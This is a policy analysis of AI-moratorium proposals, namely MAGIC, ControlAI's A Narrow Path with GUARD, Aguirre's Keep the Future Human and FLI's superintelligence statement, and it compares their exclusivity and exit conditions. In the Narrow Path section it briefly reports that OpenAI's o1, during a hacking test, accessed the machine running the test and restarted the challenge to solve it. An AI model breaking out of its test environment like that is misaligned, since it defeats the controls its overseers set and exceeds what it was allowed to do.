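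Near the end, the paper describes its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". The sentence before this contrasts a moratorium on "unauthorized models" with progress inside MAGIC, so the line does not promise to let others build eventually, although it sounds that way on its own. The prohibition is less than absolute because MAGIC may build and most ordinary AI falls below the threshold. The word "unauthorized" leaves room for somebody to authorise an outside project, but the paper describes no procedure for this and calls MAGIC the sole authorised institution.

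The paper's historical comparisons would support a different kind of rule from MAGIC's computation threshold. It cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and the replacement of leaded petrol. Governments meant those bans to last, but companies remained free to sell safer substitutes. A similar AI treaty would permanently ban opaque models and let anyone build the safe kind. MAGIC's threshold depends only on the amount of computation, so it applies to both kinds.

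Miotti presented the plan in a *TIME* article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. He would make it illegal for anyone outside the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to "independently pursue AGI development", and he gives no end date for the ban. MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe, and sharing them would not give outsiders a right to do the same research. He cites CERN as a precedent, although CERN has no monopoly.

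Miotti also wants to take AGI development "out of the hands of private firms", which is a separate reason for exclusivity from safety. A monopoly justified by danger loses its justification once other developers can build safely, but one meant to keep such a powerful technology out of private control could reasonably continue even then. Miotti does not separate the two reasons, so his article fits either a temporary or a permanent monopoly.

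Hausenloy and colleagues most likely gave no end date because they were not writing at that level of detail. They set aside political feasibility and the specific rules for enforcing the ban, and they offer MAGIC as one possible scenario. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first passing national moratoriums, which then lead to a treaty. Each national law would have to be ended separately and could outlast the treaty. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, did give a figure in its next plan, *A Narrow Path*. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, that plan begins with a twenty-year moratorium.

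### The safety test in "Taking control"

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended MAGIC to the governments attending the British summit. MAGIC would still be the world's only AGI project, but they added that it "enables innovation to occur once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that the innovation would be safe and beneficial.

They do not say whose innovation they mean, and a hopeful company might think the sentence includes its own. A paragraph later, they specify that once MAGIC's researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence "that they can develop powerful AI systems safely", those same people may go ahead. The most natural reading is that passing the test lets MAGIC move to the next stage without changing what outsiders may do.

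Companies do have a way to get permission for less powerful systems. Miotti and Wasil divide AI development into three bands:

- Below a "danger threshold", MAGIC leaves developers alone.
- Between the danger threshold and 10^24 FLOP, a company may build if it convinces a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may build.

To convince the regulator, a company might show that its system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. The proposal could have extended this licensing procedure above 10^24 FLOP for a time when safety science had improved, but it does not. It also acknowledges that AI experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety in this sense, so even the middle band might stay closed for some time.

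MAGIC itself would set and update the upper threshold, so it would decide the extent of its own monopoly. Member states would meet at least once a year to discuss changes, but Miotti and Wasil do not say who would prevail if the members and MAGIC disagreed. The threshold would stay the same unless someone acted to change it.

The authors do recognise that a threshold that restricts too much could delay safe development. (They mix up the two possible errors, writing that a threshold set too low would let outsiders build AGI, which would happen if it were set too high.) The word "delay" implies that outsiders would eventually get to build, but this is a lot to infer from one word.

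A passage drafted for governments to adopt at the summit calls MAGIC "a long-term solution to reach a stable, global equilibrium on AI". This is the best evidence in the four texts that Miotti had a lasting institution in mind, though an institution can last while its monopoly shrinks. Governments would see a treaty six months after the summit, and most major AI powers would sign within twelve. After the signing, the timetable includes only yearly meetings.

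### The draft treaty

The treaty meant to put all this into effect exempts no project, so at the outset it is a moratorium without exclusivity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that every party prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. A separate paragraph of Article II forbids AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they need.

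Under Article VI, the parties would negotiate to create an international agency that would enforce the treaty, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the thresholds. The article also has the clearest exit condition in any of the four texts. The main threshold "may be lifted" if the agency has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

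This provision would be difficult to use. The word "may" gives the agency a choice, so outsiders could not demand that it lift the threshold even if the evidence were overwhelming. The agency would not exist when the treaty began, and the parties promise only to negotiate about it in good faith. Until the agency exists, a yearly conference in Geneva would review the threshold, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing it, so a deadlock would leave it at 10^24 FLOP.

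Lifting the threshold would also leave the separate ban on AGI and superintelligence in place. To remove that ban, the parties would have to amend the treaty. Because the treaty has no amendment clause, the Vienna Convention would apply. It allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement, but the amendment does not bind a party that refuses it.

The test is also the wrong one for deciding whether to lift the threshold, because it covers only whether the agency could build superintelligence safely. Lifting the threshold would remove the compute limit for everybody, including developers with far less skill or caution. The preamble has a more suitable standard, which is that the international community should be confident that people can control the technology and that the necessary national and international governance should be in place. But Miotti and Wasil left the governance requirement out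 of Article VI.

The draft has no duration clause, so it would last indefinitely under the default rule that Koremenos describes. It would take effect after only two ratifications. A state could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and the notice would have to explain those events.

Miotti and Wasil drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has almost the same withdrawal clause as their AI draft, with three months' notice. That treaty also required its parties to hold a conference after twenty-five years to decide how much longer it should last, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The AI draft's yearly conferences may discuss anything, but none has to decide whether the ban should continue.

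### The objection to exempting any project

Some advocates of a compute limit reject any exempt project. Several months before the MAGIC proposal, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a ceiling on training computation in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. Like MAGIC's, the ceiling would fall over time, but he wanted "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries".

The reasoning is that a cap makes sense only because nobody knows how to build more powerful AI safely. If going somewhat above the cap is safe, governments will want to do so in their own projects and will resent a rule that stops them. If it is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too, because guards and an isolated network make a model harder to steal but may not contain one that is cleverer than the people running it. The exemption also makes the treaty harder to defend politically, since a government would have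 to explain to its public why a foreign laboratory may build something that is banned everywhere else on the grounds that it could kill everyone.

The MAGIC texts contain the material for a good reply. The cap limits computation because, with today's methods, computation roughly tracks danger, and MAGIC would be trying to replace those methods. It would have to build safe systems as capable as existing ones before attempting anything stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that, in an open market, safer designs would lose to opaque models given more computing power. A developer with no rivals could use the safer designs, or stop development, without being overtaken. And if nobody may look for the evidence that would justify ending the ban, a temporary ban could become permanent by neglect.

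How well this reply works depends on what counts as proof. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts do not know how to show that a powerful system is safe. If MAGIC took its rules literally, it would stop at the second step until someone worked out how. It would then be fairly harmless, but it would have little need for permission to go further. If it could proceed on weaker evidence, the objection would apply in full, and MAGIC's researchers and world leaders, many of whom would want to continue, would weigh that evidence.

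The disagreement is smaller over MAGIC's early work. Yudkowsky considered one exception to the ban, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where it talks or plans. He would drop the exception if it complicated the ban. It could cover MAGIC's narrow scientific systems, but not its later general-purpose ones.

The draft treaty avoids the objection by exempting nobody. But its agency needs evidence that it can build superintelligence safely, and the treaty forbids every party to develop or possess anything close to superintelligence. The agency could do some of the research on systems below the threshold, but it would need an exemption for the rest. The parties could grant one when they create the agency, which would then be very similar to MAGIC.

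## 2024: A Narrow Path and its twenty-year first phase

In October 2024, a year after the MAGIC proposal, ControlAI published a plan to keep superintelligence from driving humanity extinct. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, presented it as a comprehensive answer to that danger. (The last two signed with forum usernames.) They wanted a response that would work "for at least 20 years", and *A Narrow Path* divides it into three phases:

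- Phase 0, Safety: countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from building AI beyond human control.
- Phase 1, Stability: international institutions keep those controls from collapsing when states compete or somebody builds in secret.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: researchers develop a science of intelligence and use it to build transformative AI, which could speed up science and automate a good deal of work while people stay in control of it.

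### What the twenty years means

Miotti explained the twenty years as a planning tool rather than the length of a legal ban after which companies may build again. In an interview soon after publication, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the host, Gus Docker, asked why he had chosen twenty years and not five or fifty. Miotti called the number "a forcing function", meaning a device that makes planners do work they might otherwise avoid. He said people who write policy tend to drift towards vague measures that might help a little, but with a number they have to ask whether all their measures together would really stop superintelligence for that long. He compared the exercise to solving a mathematical proof.

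That makes the twenty years a design target. The first phase's arrangements are meant to last that long, but this doesn't imply that anyone expects to dismantle them afterward.

The twenty-year figure is also an estimate, because the authors think their design meets the target. *A Narrow Path* says that "with correct execution", Phase 0 should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next twenty years. The phrase "the next 20 years" doesn't give a starting date, which a legal term would need. If the period starts at publication, it ends in 2044, but if it starts when governments adopt the measures and they only do so in 2030, it ends in 2050.

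The choice of reading makes a large difference to a company waiting to build.

| Reading of the twenty years | If researchers solve the safety problem in year 12 | If the problem is still unsolved in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | The ban runs for eight more years unless governments change it | The ban lapses anyway |
| Design target | Governments can relax the ban early | The ban stays in force |
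| Estimate of how long the measures hold | The law is unaffected | The ban stays in force but may stop working |

Miotti chose twenty years mostly because governments move slowly. Institutions and a new science take years to build, and people usually underestimate how long such projects take. He knows people who think twenty years is too short, and others who think it is too long. He also thinks the world could finish the work sooner if it hurried.

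Twenty years is longer than the three to fifteen years that A Narrow Path expects superintelligence to take if nobody intervenes. The low end matches a recent estimate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The high end allows for a slowdown in the gains from training larger models.

Docker suggested that, in principle, the ban should last until people understand these systems and can make them safe, and that twenty years gives people something to rally around. Miotti agreed.

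### Making a ban last that long

A compute threshold could not hold for twenty years by itself. Even at the slow end of Barnett's range, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which compounds to a factor of about 3.5 billion over twenty years. If a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, a limit that never changed would have to be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP to rule out such a system for the whole period. One AI chip doing 10^15 operations a second would reach that limit in five minutes.

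In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti also mentions OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by using more computation after training. A limit on training does not cover that extra computation. Phase 0 therefore combines a licensing system with three rules about what an AI system can do.

1. AI may not improve other AI. The rule covers what the authors call "found systems", which developers grow through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. GPT-4 could not contribute considerably to building GPT-5, but a company could still use AI to transcribe its meetings or design chips.
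2. AI must not be able to break out of the environment its developers put it in. During OpenAI's own tests, o1 faced a hacking challenge that was broken. It got into the machine that ran the test and started a new copy of the challenge, which it then solved. Miotti counts this as escaping through one barrier of several.
3. Developers must know a system's limits before they release it. For AlphaFold this is fairly easy, since it only predicts protein structures. The developer of a general chatbot might satisfy a regulator by showing that nothing in the training data could have taught it chemistry.

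Companies would also need a licence for models above a certain compute threshold. To catch equally capable models below it, regulators would compare AI systems with remote workers. A system that outperformed those workers would count as above the threshold, however little compute went into it.

This test matters a great deal to the twenty-year target. The first rule slows algorithmic progress by keeping machines out of AI research, but human researchers may keep finding better methods. If they do, governments would have to rely on the comparison with remote workers instead of the compute threshold, and they would have to develop that test almost from scratch. Miotti says the first attempts will be imperfect, and likens them to the early days of measuring temperature, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot.

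Early readers doubted the rule against AI improving AI. One pointed out that the definition of a found system covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product. Another expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. Miotti admits that the rule covers a spectrum, and would leave borderline cases to the courts. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work in 2024. It would be hard for governments to use a rule with unclear limits to stop a practice that companies had come to rely on, and to keep it from resuming for two decades.

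ControlAI proposes a more robust control on physical computing power, in which governments would cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as limit each training run. A developer who decided to break the rules would then need a long time to finish an illegal run, or would have to smuggle in more chips. Arms-control experts call the time from that decision to a finished run the breakout time.

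In an invented example, the cap is 10^18 operations a second and training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP. The run would last 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, and inspectors would have that long to notice it. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, the run would take less than four months. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve the time it gives them to react.

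National regulators would enforce these rules. They could shut down a training run, revoke a licence permanently or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

### When one phase gives way to the next

The plan moves from one phase to the next when certain conditions are met. As Miotti describes it, the world first makes itself safe, then builds an international system stable enough to keep rivals and rogue developers in check, and only then turns to the benefits. *A Narrow Path* summarizes Phase 2 as beginning once the world has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system in place. That summary does not tie the change to a date or name anyone who would declare a phase complete.

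The plan's phases must overlap. Miotti's list of things to finish within the twenty years of Phase 0 includes new international institutions, safety laws in every major AI country, global coordination, and the scientific foundations for safe transformative AI. Phase 1 covers the institutions and Phase 2 the science, so the protections of Phase 0 have to stay in place while most of the rest of the plan is under way.

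The ban on superintelligence would continue into Phase 2. Miotti describes the goal of that phase as transformative AI, "not super intelligence". He hopes a science of intelligence would show where superintelligence begins. Developers could then stay well short of that point, as safety engineers do with a bridge's breaking point.

Outsiders could still gain from this. As long as nobody can measure intelligence directly, a cautious government has to set its limits far below the point of danger, which will also restrict some harmless systems. A precise measure might let companies build much closer to that point. This is an inference, but it is the most plausible way the plan would give developers more freedom over time.

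Miotti thinks developers could learn to set reliable limits on general-purpose systems, though he finds it very hard to imagine them doing so for full superintelligence.

### GUARD

The plan's joint research project is called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. In the interview, Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria would sign an agreement that might slow its economic growth, and Miotti offered GUARD as a reason to join. Members would do some of the riskiest and potentially most valuable AI research together, in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, with the kind of security that governments use for national secrets. GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do, and it would share its results with the signatories once it had proved them safe.

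A separate body, the International AI Safety Commission, would monitor compliance. Miotti models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track the world's computing power and check that each country licenses its developers and enforces the safety rules. Countries would also monitor each other. The commission would presumably inspect GUARD too, but Miotti doesn't say so explicitly.

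Miotti's remarks together divide AI into three levels: licensed companies may work up to a limit, only GUARD may go beyond it, and nobody may build superintelligence. The last prohibition seems to bind GUARD as well, because he presents the laboratory as an alternative to countries going ahead alone and crossing the line into superintelligence, and he wants it to produce AI that is a tool people control. If so, GUARD's exclusivity would cover only research between the companies' limit and superintelligence, whereas MAGIC could keep going for as long as it could prove its systems safe.

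Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Miotti says that people have "a really hard time drawing this line right now", and he leaves the science needed to draw it to Phase 2. GUARD belongs to Phase 1, so for some years it would do the most advanced AI research in the world without knowing where its ceiling was. Its researchers could stay well below the ceiling, but the further below they stayed, the less GUARD could do that a licensed company could not.

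Miotti describes GUARD's privilege without giving a date or condition for ending it, though some of what he says elsewhere suggests it could shrink. Phase 2 includes AI engineering that is safe by design, and he wants companies to find their own ways to prove that their systems cannot do dangerous things. If they learned to prove this for more advanced systems, the safety argument for keeping them out would weaken.

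But Miotti also gives GUARD a second purpose, preventing misuse, which has no obvious end. Docker pointed out that many of GUARD's discoveries could be used for harm as well as good, and wondered whether Nigeria would ever receive them. Miotti agreed that misuse "will not go away" even if researchers learn to control AI completely. Some people would use a tool like AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology to design new pathogens. GUARD might therefore release certain results only to the governments of member countries. If the fear of misuse justifies restricting what GUARD releases, it also justifies restricting who else may do the research, and the fear would be just as reasonable in fifty years.

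One early reader proposed letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, to win the industry's support. GUARD would then also have investors with a financial interest in keeping competitors out.

The plan therefore needs two labels. The ban on superintelligence is open-ended, with a minimum goal of twenty years. The length of GUARD's sole right to do research above the companies' limit is unstated. Both labels rest on the authors' summary and Miotti's interview, so a more specific clause in the full plan would override them.

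### Whether China would keep to it

In June 2025 the research group Apart Research held a policy sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. One participant studied the incentives of the Chinese officials and companies that would have to carry out Phase 0.

The study's most important argument is that China would lose less by breaking a treaty as it learned to supply its own chips, especially if other countries were slow to punish violations. In 2025 China still struggled to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it had good reason to honour a treaty that protected its access to foreign markets and its reputation. The United States depended less on others for its AI, so it already had less to lose by breaking the treaty.

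The study describes one way the treaty could collapse. Chinese factories begin to produce advanced chips at scale, and Chinese models approach the frontier. Both governments start to wonder whether reaching advanced AI first would be worth more than the treaty. One of them openly backs a laboratory with military ties that gets around the rules, the other responds in kind, and the race resumes.

All of this could happen well within twenty years. Exclusivity would then end because a powerful member no longer wanted it, whatever condition the authors had in mind for moving to the next phase.

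Miotti had offered several replies months before the study. His main argument is that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so a government acting in its own interest should not build it. He would also impose sanctions on countries that break the rules and give those that keep them access to GUARD's research. If cooperation failed, he thinks countries would have to force each other to stop, and "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky".

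A government with its own chips has less to fear from export controls, and if it also has excellent laboratories, it has less to gain from a shared one. Only the common danger gives it a reason to stay in the agreement regardless of its chip supply. How long China or the United States would stay therefore depends on whether their leaders believe that superintelligence would escape their control. If they think the risk is exaggerated, or that their own engineers could handle it, the agreement offers them less as their countries become more self-sufficient.

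The study also objects that the plan addresses the danger of a state defecting only in Phase 1, when the treaty system already exists. The study recommends offering the incentives from the start, including senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and advanced chips with built-in controls on their use. It also recommends that every party commit early to sharing the gains if one of them develops safe and profitable AGI.

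Its other three criticisms concern how well the rules would work in China even if the government meant to keep them:

- The plan relies on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which China's system does not readily allow. The study points to civil nuclear power as a better model. There, Chinese agencies inside ministries run by the Communist Party work alongside IAEA inspectors.
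- Local officials might shield a successful AI company that brings their region growth and prestige. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.
- Laboratories might train several models below the threshold and merge them afterwards. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had also come close to much larger Western ones with far less training computation.

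The second and third could happen anywhere, as the study partly concedes. It adds that the United States and the leading AI companies may now be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China is.

Another entry in the sprint, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), concludes that its recommended improvements "still won't guarantee" twenty years without superintelligence, but would leave the world better prepared to deal with such a system if somebody built one. A reviewer singled out its point that Phase 0 gives countries too little incentive to join the treaty, a criticism close to the one in the China study.

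### What ControlAI campaigned for afterwards

In 2025 ControlAI turned from designing institutions to persuading legislators. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI proposes to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then explain them to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask these people to take a position. ControlAI wants individual countries to pass these measures first and then build enough pressure for an international treaty.

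The campaign keeps most of Phase 0. Countries would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous abilities such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden abilities, and developers of advanced AI would need a licence. ControlAI cites *A Narrow Path* as the groundwork for these measures, but the campaign plan does not mention the twenty years or GUARD.

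The campaign's proposal leaves out GUARD, so it exempts no project from the ban and falls under "no exclusivity". The ban has no stated length. ControlAI may still want GUARD later, since a joint laboratory makes little sense before there is a treaty to create it.

The bill's omission of the twenty-year figure is easier to explain. Miotti needed a number to test whether his measures were strong enough, but a legislator voting for a ban doesn't need one. A figure in the bill might well become an expiry date, which Miotti never intended.

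The campaign has made some progress with the first step towards a treaty, getting politicians to acknowledge the danger. In a pilot lasting less than three months, more than twenty British parliamentarians publicly supported the campaign, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and has a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI plans to expand in the United States and establish itself in the rest of the G7, which does not include China.

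## March 2025: Keep the Future Human and a ban without an exclusive developer

In March 2025, five months after *A Narrow Path* appeared, Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote it in his own name. He asks governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, exempting nobody, and to support AI that people can control. He gives no date for reopening the gates, but he discusses reopening them several times, sometimes proposing a rule and sometimes only speculating.

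### What the gates shut out

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties that match its initials: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard no single person could meet. Superintelligence far exceeds that standard.

The plan would still allow most AI that lacks one of the three properties. Aguirre calls such AI "Tool AI" if people can reliably control it. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold is highly capable at its task, but both are narrow. A general system that answers hard questions without acting on its own would also qualify. Aguirre thinks these tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, although he accepts that some cures would take longer to find. He also warns that the three properties are hard to separate,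 because developers who greatly increase one tend to increase the others.

### The caps in numbers

Aguirre would start with two caps. Nobody could train a system with more than 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote, or run one faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run faster than 10^18 FLOP per second.

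The speed cap deals with models that improve their answers by computing for longer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, and that a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To match that speed, o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is the cap. A model that needed ten times as much computation per puzzle could legally run at only about a tenth of human speed.

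To stop developers from getting around the training cap by using a huge model to teach a small one, Aguirre adds the huge model's training compute to the small model's total.

The chips would help to enforce the caps. Large clusters would stop working without regular permission from a remote "governor". Several bodies could share this role, and a minimum number of them would have to approve. If three of five governors had to sign, for example, any three could shut a cluster down by refusing. Because each permission would soon expire, a deadlock among the governors would stop the computation.

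### A weaker barrier for AGI

The caps are mainly a barrier to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, so for AGI he relies on liability and licensing.

Companies that build or run AI with all three properties would be liable for any harm it causes, even if they were not careless, and everyone involved in the product would share that liability. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal charges in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that the system used less than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Aguirre hopes this would persuade companies not to build full AGI "until and unless" they can make it trustworthy.

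Under his licensing scheme, a company would need its own country's regulator to approve a safety and security plan before training AGI below the caps. Before releasing the system, it would have to guarantee a low risk of major harm and build in an off switch that nobody could remove.

These measures work more like a very demanding licence than the prohibition on full AGI that Aguirre describes. One national regulator could let one company build AGI while the ban on superintelligence stayed in force everywhere. AGI and superintelligence could therefore be permitted years apart, by different decisions.

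### What would reopen the gates

Aguirre's remarks about reopening range from formal rules to speculation.

| What would have to happen | Who would decide | Status in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| An international agreement to lift the compute cap | The countries in the agreement | Required for any system above the caps |
| A finding that a higher cap is "safe and advisable" | A new international agency | Required, with provable safety as a suggested standard |
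| Approval of a safety plan, then a safety guarantee before release | National regulators | Required for AGI below the caps |
| Other countries refusing to join an American pause | The US government | An option in the first stage |
| Scientific understanding, capable governance and a worldwide discussion | "Humanity as a whole" | A principle without a procedure |
| A wish for controllable AGI, or for AI to run the world | Unspecified | Imagined |

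The American pause would be the easiest to end. Aguirre suggests that the US government first ask companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP and tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps. The pause could therefore end within months for reasons unrelated to safety. National caps would also be "adjustable as appropriate", so until an international agreement took effect, each government could raise its own.

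The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate that agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would settle the limits in discussion with the members, and those limits would become law in each country. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that was safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". The word "say" makes this an example, so the agency might accept a weaker standard. Aguirre gives no voting rule, and it is unclear whether one country could block a change. If nobody acts, the ban continues, because his table of rules lists systems above the limits as "prohibited pending" an international decision.

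The standard may be impossible to meet for superintelligence. Aguirre compares a person controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors, and considers the impossibility close to a mathematical fact. He has some hope for general AI built by completely different methods, with safety properties that mathematicians could prove. If he is right about superintelligence and the agency insists on proof, the ban he presents as reversible would be permanent.

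The caps may stop working long before then. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, after five years a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP what had once taken 10^27. The agency would have to lower the cap a hundredfold, to the level at which companies originally only had to file reports. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, but he doesn't set a term for the ban. He comes closest when he says humanity might choose not to replace itself with machines "at least for a while!"

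### No exempt laboratory

Nobody may build AI above the caps while the ban lasts, and Aguirre makes no exception for a government or an international body. He wants a large American programme, on the scale of the Apollo project, to develop secure and controllable AI within the caps.

Yudkowsky had objected to exempting any project from a ban because the technology would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Aguirre adds the risk of war. If a laboratory came close to superintelligence, other governments would conclude either that nobody would control the result or that a rival would, and either conclusion would give them a reason to attack. Aguirre does not think any existing institution could be trusted enough to prevent this.

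Aguirre leaves open the possibility of an exclusive developer. One footnote in *Keep the Future Human* mentions proposals for a "CERN for AI". In another, he says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as sending all frontier development through a single international body, though he thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan. His objection to a laboratory exempt from the ban is therefore practical, and he might accept one that the major powers trusted. But his own plan contains no such laboratory, so this report labels it "no exclusivity, with an open-ended ban".

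### Who builds first after the ban

Under MAGIC or GUARD, one laboratory would have years of experience beyond the limit before outsiders could enter. Aguirre's plan would give no developer that advantage, and no privileged insider would gain from prolonging the ban. However, companies and countries could begin racing again when the ban ended.

If the agency raised the training cap to 10^28 FLOP in 2040, a company with a cluster that performs 10^21 operations a second could finish a run of that size in about four months, while a company with a tenth of that computing power would need more than three years. The companies with the most chips would finish first, unless their regulators delayed them. Because AGI developers need approval from their own country before training, a quick or lenient regulator could also give its companies a head start.

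Aguirre does not set an order in which developers may build once the ban is lifted. He says it would be easier to stop AGI from developing into superintelligence if it were relatively centralised and its developers felt no pressure to race. That suggests he would want only a few developers after the ban, or perhaps one, but this is an inference. A government that agreed with him would have to negotiate the order before lifting the ban, because the countries with the most chips would have little reason to wait afterwards.

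Having no exempt laboratory also changes how anyone could show that it was time to lift the ban. MAGIC would gather evidence by building progressively stronger systems. Aguirre would rely on mathematical proof, such as a proof that people can always switch a system off. When he wrote, researchers could prove simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI tools to extend this to much longer ones. Research could continue during the ban because a proof could be ready before anyone built the system it described. The proof would still depend on a correct description of what "safe" means, which is harder to write for a system that acts in the world than for one that only needs an off switch.

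### The October 2025 statement

Aguirre's institute later asked the public to support a much shorter demand. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

1. broad scientific consensus "that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. It exempts no project, so it has the same label as Aguirre's plan.

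The phrase "not lifted before" sets only a minimum length for the ban, so governments that followed the statement could keep the ban in place after both conditions were met.

Even the people who signed the call for a prohibition disagree about what kind of measure it is. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause that the institute had sought in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A government could cite the first signatory to keep the ban as long as possible, or Russell to lift it as soon as developers had adequate safeguards.

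### Who would certify a scientific consensus

The statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or which scientists' views count. Many of the scientists who know the most about frontier AI are employed by the companies that want to build it.

Suppose a survey in 2035 finds that 80 percent of company researchers and 40 percent of university researchers expect superintelligence to be safe. The overall figure is 70 percent if company researchers outnumber academics three to one, but 60 percent if the two groups are given equal weight. A government looking for a "broad" consensus could accept the first figure and reject the second, even though both come from the same answers. MIRI's draft agreements from late 2025 contain more detailed conditions.

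The word "will" in the first condition also matters. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a hurried company would use it. To agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, they would have to know something about who would build it and under what rules. Read strictly, the condition therefore requires governments to decide who may build superintelligence before they lift the ban.

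A few months later, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) used looser wording. It would ban superintelligence "until" there is broad consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. "Can" requires only that safety be possible, and "until" implies that the ban ends once both conditions are met. The change may be accidental, since the declaration's signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. Another principle opposes AI monopolies that concentrate power, which would be hard to reconcile with support for a single international developer.

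### What would count as public support

The second condition is easier to measure, but the statement gives no threshold and does not specify whose public must agree. The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

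People can read these poll figures loosely. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone outside the 5 percent. Someone in favour of building it could later count every undecided person as a supporter.

The poll also suggests that the two conditions are linked. Many of the 64 percent may accept superintelligence once scientists do, so a scientific consensus could produce much of the public support. But Americans cannot consent for the rest of the world, and public opinion would be hard to measure in countries without free elections or independent polling.

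Governments might prefer a vote by elected representatives, but representatives can also be divided. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### Whether the vagueness is a fault

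One opponent criticized the exit conditions more than the ban itself. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, recounts an exchange with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He also thought enforcement would require a global body with almost unchecked power.

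Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball. Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour had not needed to define "child" or "labour" before demanding a ban. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

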